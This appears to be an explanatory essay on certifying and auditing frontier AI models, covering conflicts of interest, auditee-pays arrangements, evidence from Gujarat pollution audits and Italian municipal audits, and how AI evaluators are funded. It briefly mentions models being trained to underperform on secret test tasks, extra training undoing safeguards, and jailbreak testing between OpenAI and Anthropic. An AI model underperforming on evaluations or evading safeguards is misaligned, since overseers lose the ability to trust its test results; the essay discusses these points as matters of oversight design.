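Suppose a developer's framework contains this invented but typical promise: "We will thoroughly test our models for dangerous cyber capabilities before deployment and apply appropriate safeguards." An auditor could rarely find that the developer had broken it, because the developer decides what counts as thorough, dangerous and appropriate, and can argue that letting its own staff use a model is not deployment.

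A certifier could replace the promise with rules like these, in which the numbers are only illustrations:

- The rules apply to every model that anyone outside the team that trained it can use, including the developer's other staff.
- Before that use begins, an outside tester gives the model 40 network break-in tasks that the certifier has chosen, with ten attempts at each. The tester uses a version that the developer has not trained to refuse such requests.
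- If the model completes five or more tasks, nobody outside the training team may use it until other testers have spent 200 hours trying to get the safeguarded version to complete them, without a single success.
- The developer gives the auditor complete logs of both tests within ten days.
- Only the certifier may change these rules. It must publish a proposed change and invite comments first, and every certificate must name the version of the rules that applied.

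If a model completes seven tasks and the developer lets its engineers use it the next day, the developer does not meet the standard. Two auditors who read the same logs should reach the same verdict, and a rejected developer could see which rule it broke. The certifier would also find it harder to favour a large client or keep out a newcomer.

This precision has drawbacks. A model that completes four tasks passes, however alarming those four are. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, so the certifier would have to keep them secret until it retired them, publishing only their number, their type and the pass mark. Until then, outsiders would have to trust its choice of tasks. The tasks would also go out of date much faster than rules for organic farming, so the certifier would need to replace them often.

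The certifier must also decide what happens when a developer updates a certified model. It could adopt the rule in UL's contract with the butane importer, under which the certificate does not cover a new version until the certifier has verified that the differences are superficial. For an AI model, that would mean repeating at least some of the tests, because a small amount of extra training can undo a model's safeguards.

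## Which conflicts the ban removes and which it leaves

An audit need not end in a certificate, so the owner-use ban matters for AI only if someone registers a certification mark for AI or legislators copy the ban into a law on audits. Its effect would then depend on who certifies and what else they sell.

The table applies the US wording to five arrangements. "By analogy" means that the wording does not cover the arrangement, or probably does not, but the reason for the ban still applies.

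| Arrangement | Does the ban catch it? | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A developer certifies its own model | Yes, by its terms | Favouring its own product |
| Developers certify each other's models | By analogy | Competition, or an exchange of favours |
| An industry association certifies models | By analogy, if members' products count as its own | Competition with non-members |
| The auditor sells AI products | By its terms if they carry its mark, by analogy if they compete with the developer's, otherwise no | Competition or dependence |
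| A developer pays an independent auditor | No | Dependence |

### A developer certifies its own model

If a developer registered a certification mark, for example SAFE MODEL, and put it on its own chatbot, that use would be a ground for cancelling the registration. The developer could still award itself a seal that it had registered as an ordinary trademark.

Developers publish their own test results and do not use seals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. It contrasts them with Boeing, which would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly.

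Boeing is a less reassuring example. Brundage and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated more and more of its checking to the company, until Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

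The FAA builds no aircraft, so it would have complied with an owner-use ban throughout. The ban applies to the owner of a mark but not to the people who do the owner's checking. A non-profit that owned an AI safety mark and sold no AI could comply while leaving the testing to the developer's own staff. A legislator who copies the ban should extend it to everyone who carries out the checks or decides the result.

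### Developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so the tests could run. Anthropic published its findings on its *Alignment Science Blog* that summer.

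OpenAI's tests of the Claude models gave mixed results, though each company may have had a motive to mark the other down. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at sticking to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made more things up.

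OpenAI also disclosed flaws in its tests. Its testers had developed the prompts for one test by attacking OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak test the automatic grader made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3. A company trying to damage its rival could have left out the grader's mistakes. But neither company could keep the other's models off the market, so the exercise is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could.

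If OpenAI owned a certification mark and granted it only to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's own models would not carry the mark. As with the dishwasher maker that keeps its label off its own machines, the US wording probably would not cover this, but the British and EU wording would. If OpenAI and Anthropic owned a mark jointly and both used it, the US wording would probably apply too.

Rivals who certify each other may also be too lenient. Each needs the other's approval and can grant its own expecting the same in return. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant companies could certify each other in a way that keeps out newcomers without making anyone much safer.

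The title refers to a second round of tests that never took place. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks. A summary by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The legally binding agreement would have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. According to Ehsan, the companies got as far as drafting contracts and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

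Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests some obstacles to companies testing their rivals' models. A tester learns where a rival's safeguards fail, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A competitor's written warning would also be awkward evidence in court against a company that released its model anyway.

If a legislator extended the ban to competitors, they would no longer be tempted to judge a rival harshly or trade favours, because they would have no certificate to refuse or exchange. Their expertise would still be useful, since they could test a rival's model and pass their findings to an independent auditor, who would check them and decide whether to certify the model.

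### An industry association owns the mark

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already publishes its members' practices for outside assessments. If it registered a certification mark, it could truthfully declare that it makes and sells no models, just as the film studios' association makes no films.

Its members could still write the standard to suit themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this could amount to regulatory capture. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw access or update safeguards after release.

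An association persuaded by Amodei's argument could require every certified model to allow both, and no open-weight model would qualify. The equal treatment rule would not help the excluded developers, because the association would be applying its standard uniformly. They would also struggle to prove bad faith, because the safety argument is serious even though it favours the members' products.

A rule that stopped a trade association from certifying its members' products under a standard the members control would have to treat those products as the association's own. US trademark law does not treat them that way, and if it did, many trade associations would lose their certification marks.

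### An auditor with something else to sell

An auditor that sells a general-purpose model competes with the developers it audits. As written, the US ban would apply if that model carried the auditor's certification mark. Otherwise, the ban would apply only by analogy.

The auditor might instead sell something that developers buy, such as a filter for dangerous requests or advice on meeting the standard. Product testing companies commonly combine the two. UL Solutions (2026), the listed company that now does UL's testing and certification, also sells software and advice. An auditor that sells to developers has a reason to be lenient with its customers, and if it advised a developer on safeguards, it may later have to judge its own advice. The ban covers neither problem, just as it allows the wood preservative maker in the examiners' manual to certify timber treated with its own product.

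### An independent auditor that the developer pays

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although there are many questions about the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that sells no AI already complies with the owner-use ban, so adopting the ban would change nothing for it.

More auditors will soon be in this position. An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits starting in 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several schemes in which developers would typically select and pay the private bodies that certify them.

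Certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, and a developer has a reason to choose the body least likely to fail it. Competition may therefore not keep standards high, as supporters of these schemes expect it to.

### When a false pass pays

A false pass is an approval that the auditor knows the developer has not earned. The auditor gains from giving one when

F > p × L

F is the future fees the auditor keeps by passing the developer and would lose by failing it. The chance that someone exposes the false pass is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose in clients, damages and penalties, so the expected loss is pL.

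In an invented example, a false pass would bring an auditor $6 million in future fees from a developer (F), and exposure would cost it $40 million (L). If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, so the false pass leaves the auditor $4 million better off on average. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is $8 million and the auditor is $2 million worse off on average. The auditor breaks even at 15%, which is F divided by L.

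This is a simplification. F should be the profit on the fees, and many auditors would refuse to lie even when lying was profitable. The condition measures the pressure on an auditor and does not predict what a particular auditor will do. The pressure can also affect an auditor who never makes this calculation. Brundage and colleagues point out that a bias towards the client may be unconscious.

The owner-use ban changes none of the three quantities. F comes from auditing, which the ban permits. The chance of exposure depends on whether anyone rechecks the auditor's work. L depends on how courts, regulators and clients react to a false pass. The ban's own penalty is for selling certified goods, so it does not affect L. The ban does remove a different gain, the sales that an auditor that sells competing products could win by wrongly failing a rival.

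The ban could slightly increase an audit firm's dependence on individual clients. Brundage and colleagues note that a firm can more easily limit its reliance on any one client if it also has other kinds of work, and the ban rules out one kind, selling AI.

Paying the auditor the same fee whatever it finds is sensible, but it leaves F largely intact because the auditor may still believe that its next contract depends on a favourable report. Having someone else pay the auditor could reduce F, and a recheck would raise p.

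### Access can work like a fee

An auditor that takes no money from developers still needs access to their models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and discloses that these companies have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. If an auditor loses access, its staff have less to study and its donors have less reason to give. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that $6 million in future grants depends on continued access to one developer's models. The auditor then has as much money at stake as if the developer paid it that sum directly.

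Public funding does not solve this problem while access is voluntary. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the UK AI Security Institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Whatever the companies' reasons, other evaluators could see how easily a developer can end access.

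A developer's control over who may examine its model also affects p, because it determines who could find out that the first auditor was wrong.

### Why Underwriters Laboratories has lasted

UL's long survival suggests that payment by the audited company doesn't always ruin an auditor. When electrical fires kept breaking out at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago in 1893, the city's fire insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, who founded UL as a small laboratory the following year. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* describes UL as an independent non-profit organisation funded by its clients' fees for testing and other services. The business has since become a listed company, but manufacturers still pay for the testing.

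UL's large number of clients helps protect it. UL Solutions reported more than 80,000 customers and revenue of just over $3 billion for 2025, or roughly $37,500 per customer. Five years of fees from an average customer would total less than $190,000. If exposure cost UL the same hypothetical $40 million as before, a 0.5% chance of exposure would be enough to make a false pass unprofitable. Some customers are much bigger than average, and the temptation to please them is greater.

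An auditor of frontier AI cannot spread its income so widely. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks from other fields that limit a single client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. They acknowledge that there may be too few frontier developers for the usual limits to work, and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

UL also benefits from demand by people who would lose money if its mark were unreliable. Insurers pay for fires, so they want to know which products are likely to cause them. The Institute for Law and AI explains that insurers who reduce risk can attract more customers with lower premiums and then pay out less on the policies they have sold. According to Brundage and colleagues, retailers in the EU ask manufacturers for proof that a product conforms to safety rules, and insurers take such proof into account when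 they set prices. A manufacturer therefore pays for a safety mark partly to gain the trust of insurers and retailers. A laboratory that passed everything would soon lose that trust, and its mark would no longer be worth buying.

Insurers can have great power over an industry. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse to let uninsured tankers dock, so Iran's oil exports plummeted when tankers carrying its oil could not get insurance, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

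In AI, however, some insurers are pulling back. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people in the industry see the technology as too much of a "black box". Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will give insurers the information they need to set prices. That may eventually happen, but until then auditors will lack the scrutiny from insurers that helped keep UL careful. Business customers could take the place of retailers. Ehsan expects banks, hospitals and governments to pay for externally validated models, but only after a regulator requires them.

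Failures in fire safety are also easy to see. If UL had approved a bad extinguisher design, people would have found out when they tried to put out a fire with it. A fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903 killed about 600 people. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* credits the disaster with helping to inspire the label that Merrill introduced in 1906, so that buyers could recognise lifesaving equipment that worked. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the label.

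Fromer notes that any buyer can see the mistake if a certifier declares a red product to be blue, but even an astute buyer may never notice a mistake about a hidden component or how the product was made. Much of what an AI auditor would certify is similarly hidden. Some failures do become public, such as the spate of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology that The Information mentions. But as Fortune's commentary points out, the public sees only what the companies choose to disclose. The worst failures might be impossible to hide, but nobody should wait for one to find out whether an auditor was honest.

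UL's longevity shows that manufacturers still think its mark is worth paying for, but it doesn't prove that its certificates are accurate. Some manufacturers have also had little choice. Brundage and colleagues note that regulation also drove the growth of independent testing laboratories, and that getting every manufacturer to participate often took a legal mandate.

### Is reputation enough?

Some people think an auditor's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it accurate, because an auditor that nobody trusts has nothing to sell. Legal scholars call auditors, credit-rating agencies and similar bodies gatekeepers, since companies need their approval to win the confidence of investors or customers. In *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (1998), Stephen Choi argued that the market often gives gatekeepers enough reason to be accurate. Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012)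 was less confident of this. An established certifier is hard to replace because a newcomer has no record to persuade people to rely on it, so the established one can be somewhat less careful without losing much business.

In the incentive condition, reputation is part of L, and it deters an auditor only to the extent that exposure is likely. If the invented loss rose tenfold to $400 million and the chance of exposure fell to 1%, the expected loss would be $4 million, and a false pass would still be profitable. An auditor also has a reputation among the developers who choose it, and being known as easy to work with may win it contracts.

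Arthur Andersen had about as much reputation to lose as any auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron was paying it $25 million a year for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Enron provided well under 1% of it. Even if Andersen had expected to keep that work for ten years, it would have been risking at least a year's revenue to earn about $520 million, so a 6% chance of exposure should have been enough to deter it.

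A likely explanation is that the firm as a whole did not make the decision. Brundage and colleagues report that Andersen's internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. For the partners who handled Enron, losing the client would have been a personal disaster, while the whole firm would share the damage from a scandal. F and L therefore need to be worked out for the people who sign the audit as well as for their employer. Andersen's consultants had also helped design systems that its auditors then examined, a conflict that a ban on selling energy would not have removed.

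In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm was left. Choi's side could reply that Andersen was punished for its failure, and that nobody hears about the audits that stayed honest because other firms feared the same fate. Because Andersen was also prosecuted, it is hard to tell how much of the damage to the firm came from its lost reputation alone. In any case, the punishment came after Enron's investors had lost their money.

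Reputation would probably discipline auditors less in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. A new audit firm has little reputation to lose, and its first contract with a large developer might provide most of its income. The shortage of alternatives would protect an established firm. If the law required audits and only three firms could carry them out, shutting one down for a false pass might leave developers unable to comply, so the regulator would be under pressure to let the firm continue.

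## What happens when the audited party chooses and pays

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them, and researchers have studied whether they act on it in factories, town halls, bond markets and garages. In an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays it, and auditors compete for its business. Any of these three features could cause leniency by itself, so a reform that removes one may leave the others in place. Few studies can separate their effects, and even fewer can compare an auditor's report with the truth.

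### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke. The firm then reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court that set up the system foresaw the conflict of interest. It made audit teams renew their certification every two years and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and auditors probably skipped much of it, given what they charged. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant,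 the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that they judged subject to the audit rule. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

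- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it found.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges could not compete for the audits, because they held certificates for a different class of plant.
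- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares what auditors reported with what the colleges found. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from the paper's regression estimates.

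| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| The same, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. A wish to flatter clients doesn't explain why auditors made clean plants look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than properly measuring and documenting a very low one.

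The reform reduced false passes by about 80%, from roughly 29 to five in every hundred readings, but auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm reported more violations at plants where it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the reformed system. This difference also suggests that the extra income alone did not make firms more honest, since a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

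### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

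The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The estimated average reduction in pollution depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

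### Four changes at once

The researchers tested the four parts together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The 473 plants were too few to get meaningful results from testing each part separately.

They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could keep a higher fee for themselves or return some of it to the plant. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. In the incentive condition, assignment and the central pool reduced the future fees that a false pass could protect, and rechecks raised the chance of exposure.

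Two findings hint at the separate effects. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the reformed system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. There is also weaker evidence that auditors who had just had a recheck at a plant under the old system began to report more accurately at such plants, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

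The experiment has other limits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Among plants under the old system, the colleges were more likely to visit those whose auditors also worked under the new one, so the rate of false passes found there may not hold for the whole state. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually have begun to collude with the colleges. Still, the fall in false passes is large and appears in both water and air readings.

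### Italian mayors lose their choice

Italy changed how its municipal auditors were chosen but kept their fees within the same narrow national limits. A professional auditor, or three in larger towns, must review each municipality's budget and accounts. Mayors used to control the appointment. A law of August 2011, passed during the European debt crisis, replaced their choice with a random draw from a list of accountants who had volunteered.

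Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. Each municipality switched to having its auditor chosen by random draw when the current auditor's three-year term ended, at different times between December 2012 and 2015. Mayors could not change the date, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that had not yet switched.

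Before the draw, towns often appointed auditors with close local ties. Nearly a third of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Towns reappointed their auditor for a second term 57% of the time. Under the draw, each of these figures fell to about 1%.

After the switch, the average municipality's budget surplus, excluding central government transfers and interest payments, rose by about €16 per resident, or 8%. Debt repayments rose by a similar percentage. Towns collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing owners who had been evading it, and did not cut spending. The improvement was greater where the previous auditor had been a local resident. It was also greater where that auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second, which suggests that the prospect of reappointment had encouraged leniency.

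A town's finances can improve without its auditor becoming more truthful. Italian municipal auditors also advise on budgets and tax collection, so the new ones may just have given firmer advice. Engineering colleges rechecked auditors' reports in Gujarat, but no one rechecked the Italian ones.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found the opposite effect. They estimated that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per resident. They think the finances had been bad all along and that the new auditors stopped towns from hiding it. They tested this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many kinds of genuine figures. The accounts moved closer to the predicted pattern in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

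Their result is less robust than Vannutelli's. Dropping the most extreme 1% of values at each end reduced the fall in surpluses to between €9 and €15, and surpluses rose by €23 to €36 in towns with more than 15,000 residents. The two papers also define the surplus differently. When Vannutelli repeated the analysis, the results seemed to differ mainly because the other paper included five regions with special powers over their own finances, which Vannutelli had left out.

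According to the summary of a March 2026 seminar, Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *The value of information for regulatory enforcement*, found that auditors reported more financial irregularities once the draw assigned them. The increase was larger in towns at high risk of default and in towns where auditors had previously had stronger local ties. The national Court of Auditors then took more enforcement decisions, especially against high-risk towns. Whichever paper is right about the surpluses, this supports the view that auditors chosen by the towns had been keeping problems quiet.

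The reform does not fully isolate the effect of choice, because it also practically ended reappointment and brought in many accountants who had never audited a municipality. It was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Is it the choosing or the paying?

A laboratory experiment can separate the two more cleanly. Pensamiento and Valdés ran one for *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a paper on the audits companies use to check their suppliers' working conditions and other practices. Some participants played firms with either good or bad practices. Others played auditors, who saw incomplete evidence about a firm and then reported which type it was.

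The game had three versions, and the auditor's fee was 60 tokens in each. Auditors gave favourable reports 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when the firm paid them but they were assigned at random, and 64% when the firm neither chose nor paid them. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so payment alone had no detectable effect.

When firms could choose their auditors, they favoured lenient ones. In each round, one of the two firms in a group chose first. Auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time got the job with that firm in 65% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

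The chosen auditors were more willing to report the firm as good even when they thought it was probably bad, apparently because they felt they owed it something. They had not convinced themselves that it was good. Brundage and colleagues worry about unconscious bias towards clients, but the auditors in this experiment seem to have favoured the firm knowingly.

A second run of the experiment gave weaker results. The rates of favourable reports were 69%, 64% and 62%, and the overall differences were not statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups of participants. Chosen auditors were still clearly more lenient when the evidence against the firm was strong. The participants averaged about 20 years old and had no careers at stake. The game also had no version in which the firm chose the auditor but someone else paid, so it cannot show whether choice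 alone would cause leniency.

Evidence from real factories makes payment look less harmless. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Multinational companies use these audits to find out about dangerous or illegal working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

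These were ordinary commercial audits, so the study is much more realistic than the laboratory experiment. But it did not randomly assign which suppliers paid. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, or may have more say in who audits them. Without rechecks, a low count of violations could mean either a good factory or a lenient auditor. The laboratory result is therefore better evidence of the effect of payment alone.

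### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Jiang and colleagues explain that Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

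*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because they promised higher fees or because their credit quality was lower. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

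The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. The comparison also rests on one change at one agency, and it cannot fully separate the effects of payment and choice, because an issuer that pays can take its business elsewhere.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, used defaults to test whether higher ratings were deserved. Companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. That is a little reassuring about reputation, though bond investors have the advantage of seeing who defaults.

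Ratings can also be biased when their users pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny seems to have restrained it. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it suggests that an auditor may favour whoever pays, even if the payer is someone the audit is supposed to protect.

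### Competition for lenient customers

Competition can make auditors lenient even when no single client matters much to them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. A driver whose car fails must pay for repairs and so has a reason to look for a station that will pass it. Stations with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

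Limits on what stations could charge probably made this worse, since a station that can't attract customers with a lower price can offer them an easier test. The study is observational, so differences between neighbourhoods or their cars might explain part of the association. Stations also lost customers whose cars they failed, which is harder to explain this way and is what one would expect if drivers were looking for a station that would pass them.

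Competition does not always reward leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite another of their studies, which found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also expect better incentives in markets with fewer auditors. But they say recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need a regulator to keep reporting reliable.

A certifier with low standards can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used separate data on website safety to assess sites that displayed the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. These sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, and an easy standard doesn't keep it out. Sites certified by BBBOnLine,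 a somewhat stricter programme, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

This comparison shows that a certificate can be worse than no information. It cannot show that fees made TRUSTe lax, and a site that is safe to visit can still mishandle personal data.

### How much of this applies to AI?

AI auditors probably share a bias that researchers have found among accountants, pollution inspectors and mechanics. The size of the effect is harder to predict, and the remedies may not work as well for AI audits.

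Gujarat's rechecks worked because pollution is fairly cheap to measure. An honest audit there cost about 26,000 rupees ($520) more in travel, sampling and laboratory work than an audit with no measurements. Rechecking an AI audit would take specialists much longer. In the hypothetical cyber capabilities standard described earlier, the attack on a model's safeguards alone takes 200 hours.

AI measurements are also easier to dispute. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and repeated gap between their readings was suspicious. Two honest AI testers can get very different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. If the second tester finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, unskilled or unlucky. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck could even penalise a tester for being more skilled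 than the rechecker.

AI audits should be easier to recheck than pollution audits in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model. A second auditor could run the same test on that copy months later, provided that the developer hands it over with the first auditor's complete logs. Pollution changes from day to day, so the colleges could never measure exactly what the pollution auditor had measured.

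The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. Misreporting by Gujarat's auditors was detectable because they reported so many readings just below the limit, a pattern that shows up only across many plants. A handful of developers with a few new models each would not produce enough results to reveal such a pattern. Random assignment is also less effective with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and some 22,000 accountants joined the Italian list. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, the developer could stay on good terms with all of them.

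Auditors also need time to understand a company as complicated as a frontier developer. A newer summary of Vannutelli's study reports that random assignment improved town finances more when the auditor had greater expertise, so replacing an expert auditor who is close to the client with an independent one who lacks expertise may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know the client takes a lot of effort. But Short and colleagues found that auditors who had visited before reported fewer violations, as did inexperienced teams, so a longer assignment could make auditors more knowledgeable but less likely to report violations.

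A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked being shut down and losing its water and electricity. The worst polluters cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. Where AI audits are voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can refuse it access.

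## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

Organisations that evaluate frontier AI have mostly had to decide for themselves whose money to accept. Some refuse payment from developers and others insist on it, both for reasons related to independence.

### Where evaluators get their money now

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. It has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier policy, which Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

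Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, generally asks clients for a fair market price, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, Apollo Research, 2025). In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised money from investors and was setting up a product arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Apollo could therefore sell safety tools to developers whose models it evaluates. Its norms, from two months earlier, restrict grants and investments from those developers but do not mention product sales.

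FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests how well safeguards resist attack, also charges developers market rates where it can. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that free work would subsidise private companies. It caps its combined income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, said in an appeal for donations that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It hopes to develop that revenue into a sustainable business.

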